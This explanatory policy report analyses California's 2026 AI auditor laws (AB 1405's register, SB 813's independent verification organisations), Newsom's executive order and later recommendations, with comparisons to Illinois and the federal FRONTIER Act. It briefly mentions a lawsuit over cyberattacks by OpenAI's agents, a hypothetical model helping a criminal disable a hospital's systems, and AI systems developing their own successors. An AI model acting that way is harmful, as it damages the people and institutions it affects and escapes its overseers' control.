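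The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

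Developers might not need separate audits for Illinois and the federal government. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal rules on audits, incident reporting, and risk reduction are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

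LawAI reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that lets it approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. California has also passed new laws on AI auditors.

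## California's auditor register and designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join before they sell certain audits. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a voluntary status that is harder to get than registration. California's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will require frontier developers to do so, but it keeps no list of who may do the work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, although Illinois had already set some conditions for the auditors its law requires.

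### What the register asks for

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An outsider who checked whether OpenAI had followed its framework would therefore probably need to register. Much of what evaluators do could stay outside the register, however. For example, a biologist who only tested a model's answers to questions about viruses probably would not need to register.

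To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and supplies:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any certificates or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

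The agency publishes all this information, though auditors may black out trade secrets in the procedure. Auditors must report important changes within 90 days and print their registration number on their advertising.

None of these requirements tests skill. Ruth, the IT auditor who has never tested a language model, could fill in the form truthfully and start work. The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the auditor decides whether they do, and the agency would normally look into it only after a complaint. The agency has no explicit power to turn away a weak applicant, but it can adopt further standards of competence, so it could still introduce a test through regulations.

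The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but buyers may miss the notice and see only an official number on an advert. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency must keep each report until ten years after the auditor leaves the register. The law doesn't require the agency to publish these reports, so buyers may know less about an auditor than the state does. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

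The rules on audit reports are more demanding. An auditor must describe anything within the scope of the audit that it did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a developer refused to let its engineers talk to the auditor, the auditor would have to record that as a gap in the report. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company.

### The conflict rules and the exemption for accountants

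An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie. Auditors may not judge their own work. People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company being audited until they have finished. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or who took a material part in it.

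If these rules applied now, Helen, who left a frontier developer in the spring and still owns shares in it, could not check her old employer's safety tests until next year. An audit firm could send her to check how the company reports incidents, provided she had played no real part in that. Her shares are harder to judge, because the ban on ties applies to "the auditor", which usually means the firm. The firm might still be independent if she owned few shares and was a junior member of a large team, but probably not if she owned many and led the team. If she registered as an auditor in her own name, the ban on judging her own work would stop her from checking any tests she had designed, for as long as the company used them.

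Accountants must register too, but the law treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm as meeting its rules on conflicts of interest and reports if they follow California's accountancy law and the profession's own code and standards. This spares accountants from having to follow two sets of independence rules. The profession's rules are older and more detailed than the new law's.

Besides independence, the exemption covers the rule on a team's skills and any further standards of competence that the agency adopts. If the agency required auditors to pass a practical test in evaluating models, METR would have to take it, but an accounting firm could argue that it was exempt. The accountants' own code also requires competence, but when the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, whose investigators are unlikely to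 know much about testing models.

### How the ban on taking a job shrank

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025. It stalled in a Senate committee that August and came back a year later. Much of the final text dates from amendments made on 25 August 2026, five days before both houses passed the bill.

| Subject | Drafts of 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs after the audit | No job with the company for 12 months | No seeking or accepting one during the audit |
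| Jobs before the audit | From April 2025, no audit if the company had employed the auditor in the past 12 months | No assigning people who had material responsibility for the subject in the past 12 months |
| Other ties | No financial interest except payment for the audit | No tie of any kind that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No rule | Banned |
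| Skill | No rule | The team must have the necessary skills between them |
| Published procedure | Enough detail for an outsider to judge it | The standards used and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Confidential information | Disclosure only with the company's written permission or in listed cases, such as an official inquiry | No rule |
| Audits covered | Those that a state law requires an independent auditor to do | Any audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
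| Start | January 2027 | January 2029 |

Many of these changes tightened or broadened the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted in 2025 that no state law yet required an independent AI audit, so the register would have covered nothing under the earlier definition.

The rule on auditors later working for companies they audited became much weaker in the final law. Under the earlier drafts, an auditor had to wait a year after an audit before joining the company, but now one who finishes on a Friday can start job talks on Monday. The final rule covers an auditor who negotiates a salary while writing the report, but not one who goes easy on the company because she hopes it will hire her afterwards.

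The earlier ban on taking jobs with audit clients applied to "an enrolled AI auditor", which could be a firm, so the firm's employees could have argued that it did not cover them. The ban in the final rule is much shorter, but it clearly covers the individuals who do the audit.

Committee staff explained the purpose of the longer ban but not why it was dropped. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), a July analysis, gives the ban's purpose as preventing collusion. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had tightened the rules that April by adding the ban on auditing a recent employer. The August 2026 analyses mention new standards for auditors only in general terms, and none names anyone who asked for a shorter ban.

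The same amendments exempted accountants, whose licensing board had opposed the bill. A-LIGN, a firm that audits companies' security, and Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed AI auditors, joined the list of supporters between 15 and 25 August, and Anthropic joined by the 27th. Any of them might have wanted a shorter ban, but nothing shows that they asked for it. The ban may also have looked out of place because the drafts had to override a California law that voids most agreements stopping people from taking a job.

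A shorter ban is less likely to put people off becoming auditors. US law on listed companies offers a compromise. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The person can take the job, but the firm loses the client. If AI rules copied this, a developer could get rid of an auditor critical of it by hiring one of the auditor's staff.

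### The objection that the register came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the bill premature. They argued that it set up an auditing regime before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight, and that inconsistent audits could damage trust in AI and auditing. They also said it lacked meaningful professional requirements.

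The last complaint was accurate when they made it. The August amendments added a requirement that auditors have the right skills but no way to check them, so the register is still a poor guide to quality. The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There may be no such standards for testing frontier models, in which case this duty would require very little.

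The objection is weaker as an argument against having any register. AB 1405 does not require audits, and firms were already selling them, partly because New York City requires audits of hiring tools. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that developers who test their own systems follow no common standard either. Even without an exam, the state can at least use a register to identify auditors and remove bad ones.

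The cost could do more harm than the lack of standards. The Government Operations Agency estimated $5 million to $10 million, which is described as a startup cost in a 2025 Assembly analysis but as an annual cost in the Senate's 2026 figure. The law lets the agency set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If the cost is annual and auditors cover all of it, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year if 500 registered, or $100,000 to $200,000 if only 50 did. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee, but a five-person research group might not. The agency could avoid this by charging less and paying the rest from general state funds.

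### What an independent verification organisation must show

SB 813 asks more of auditors. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has to write the criteria for choosing IVOs, and must consider at least these points:

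| Subject | What the agency must consider |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Whether the applicant can assess a system's risks and identify suitable measures and methods, and whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise |
| Conflicts | Whether it manages conflicts of interest so that money does not affect its judgement. It may charge the company market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result |
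| Independence | Whether it is free of operational or management dependence on the company, and of the company's control when it reaches conclusions |

Reviewing an applicant's methods is a better check than reviewing its certificates, as long as the officials can tell a good method from a bad one. SB 813's wording on independence is close to that of the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code also rules out financial dependence. SB 813 requires only that financial relationships do not affect the judgement of an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California if it charged market rates and had a good conflict-of-interest policy.

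The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor record-keeping
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

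The last of these is the closest either law comes to a test of whether an auditor can keep secrets. Neither law requires a background check, and amendments removed the confidentiality rule from AB 1405, so developers will have to protect themselves by contract.

Developers will have a say in the criteria, because the agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know the systems, and rivals may notice if one company tries to shape the criteria in its own favor. But all the companies would gain from criteria that let in undemanding assessors.

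Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any change in its governance or funding that bears on its independence. The report would reveal a new donor with a stake in a developer, for example, but it does not have to include the IVO's findings.

### Why a developer might hire one anyway

Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system in California. Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to do so voluntarily. In the bill's first version on AI, a certificate from an approved organisation was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but not conclusive.

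Suppose a hospital sues a developer whose model helped a criminal shut down its computers. Under the first version, the certificate could have defeated the claim. Under the second, the hospital would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Now a court would weigh the audit with the other evidence. Because the certificate protects developers less, they have less reason to hire an IVO, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

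### Newsom's order of September 2026

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
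| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | Key work done by 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The register could therefore open more than a year before anyone has to be on it. That would give the agency time to see how many auditors sign up before it settles the fees.

The order also called for advice on tougher rules, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices and having them verify the safety documents developers must file. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, adds that outsiders might write developers' safety plans. AB 1405 forbids auditors to judge their own work, so an IVO that wrote a developer's plan could not audit compliance with it, and the developer would need a second outside group to do so.

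### The recommendations of November 2026

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Hadfield has argued for years that governments should license private regulators of AI, and the report recommends something similar.

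Under the proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and release their models. IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The scheme would be much closer to the federal IVO licence in the FRONTIER Act than to SB 813.

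A bad assessor could also do more harm under the report's proposal to let officials shut a model down at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with the courts reviewing the order afterwards. Much of that evidence would probably come from IVOs. An IVO's mistake could lead officials to shut down a safe model that millions of people use, or to leave a dangerous one running. Officials would have good reason to want a practical test of skill before granting a licence, but the published accounts of the report don't mention one.

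CalMatters also reports a proposed surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would raise little from frontier audits alone. If five developers each bought four audits a year at $1 million per audit, a 10% surcharge would raise $2 million.

### Letting the state assign the auditors

The report recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting developers choose their own auditors. This should ease the "soft pressure" that a METR researcher described to the state Senate.

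The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the idea, but only as part of a larger reform. To copy that reform, California would also need to collect the fees itself and have a second IVO repeat a random share of the tests. Under the proposed surcharge, developers would apparently keep paying auditors directly.

State assignment would also make the rule on later jobs more important. If a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work, a job would be the best reward it could still offer, and AB 1405 lets the auditor accept one the day after the audit ends. If the Legislature adopts state assignment, it should reconsider the 12-month ban it dropped in August, reworded to cover the people who do the audit.

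Developers may not trust the state to choose fairly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week Newsom released the recommendations. OpenAI could reasonably worry if officials of the same state chose its inspectors. A random draw among licensed IVOs with no ties to the company would address that concern, if there were enough of them to choose from.

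None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to follow through on the plan. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks the proposals have a good chance, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and Congress seems unlikely to override state rules soon. Wiblin expects the bigger threat to come from the courts, but worries most about time. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to develop their own successors as early as next summer, and that any rules meant to slow this down must therefore be in place within nine months. The criteria for IVOs, due in May, would meet that deadline, but the register would not.
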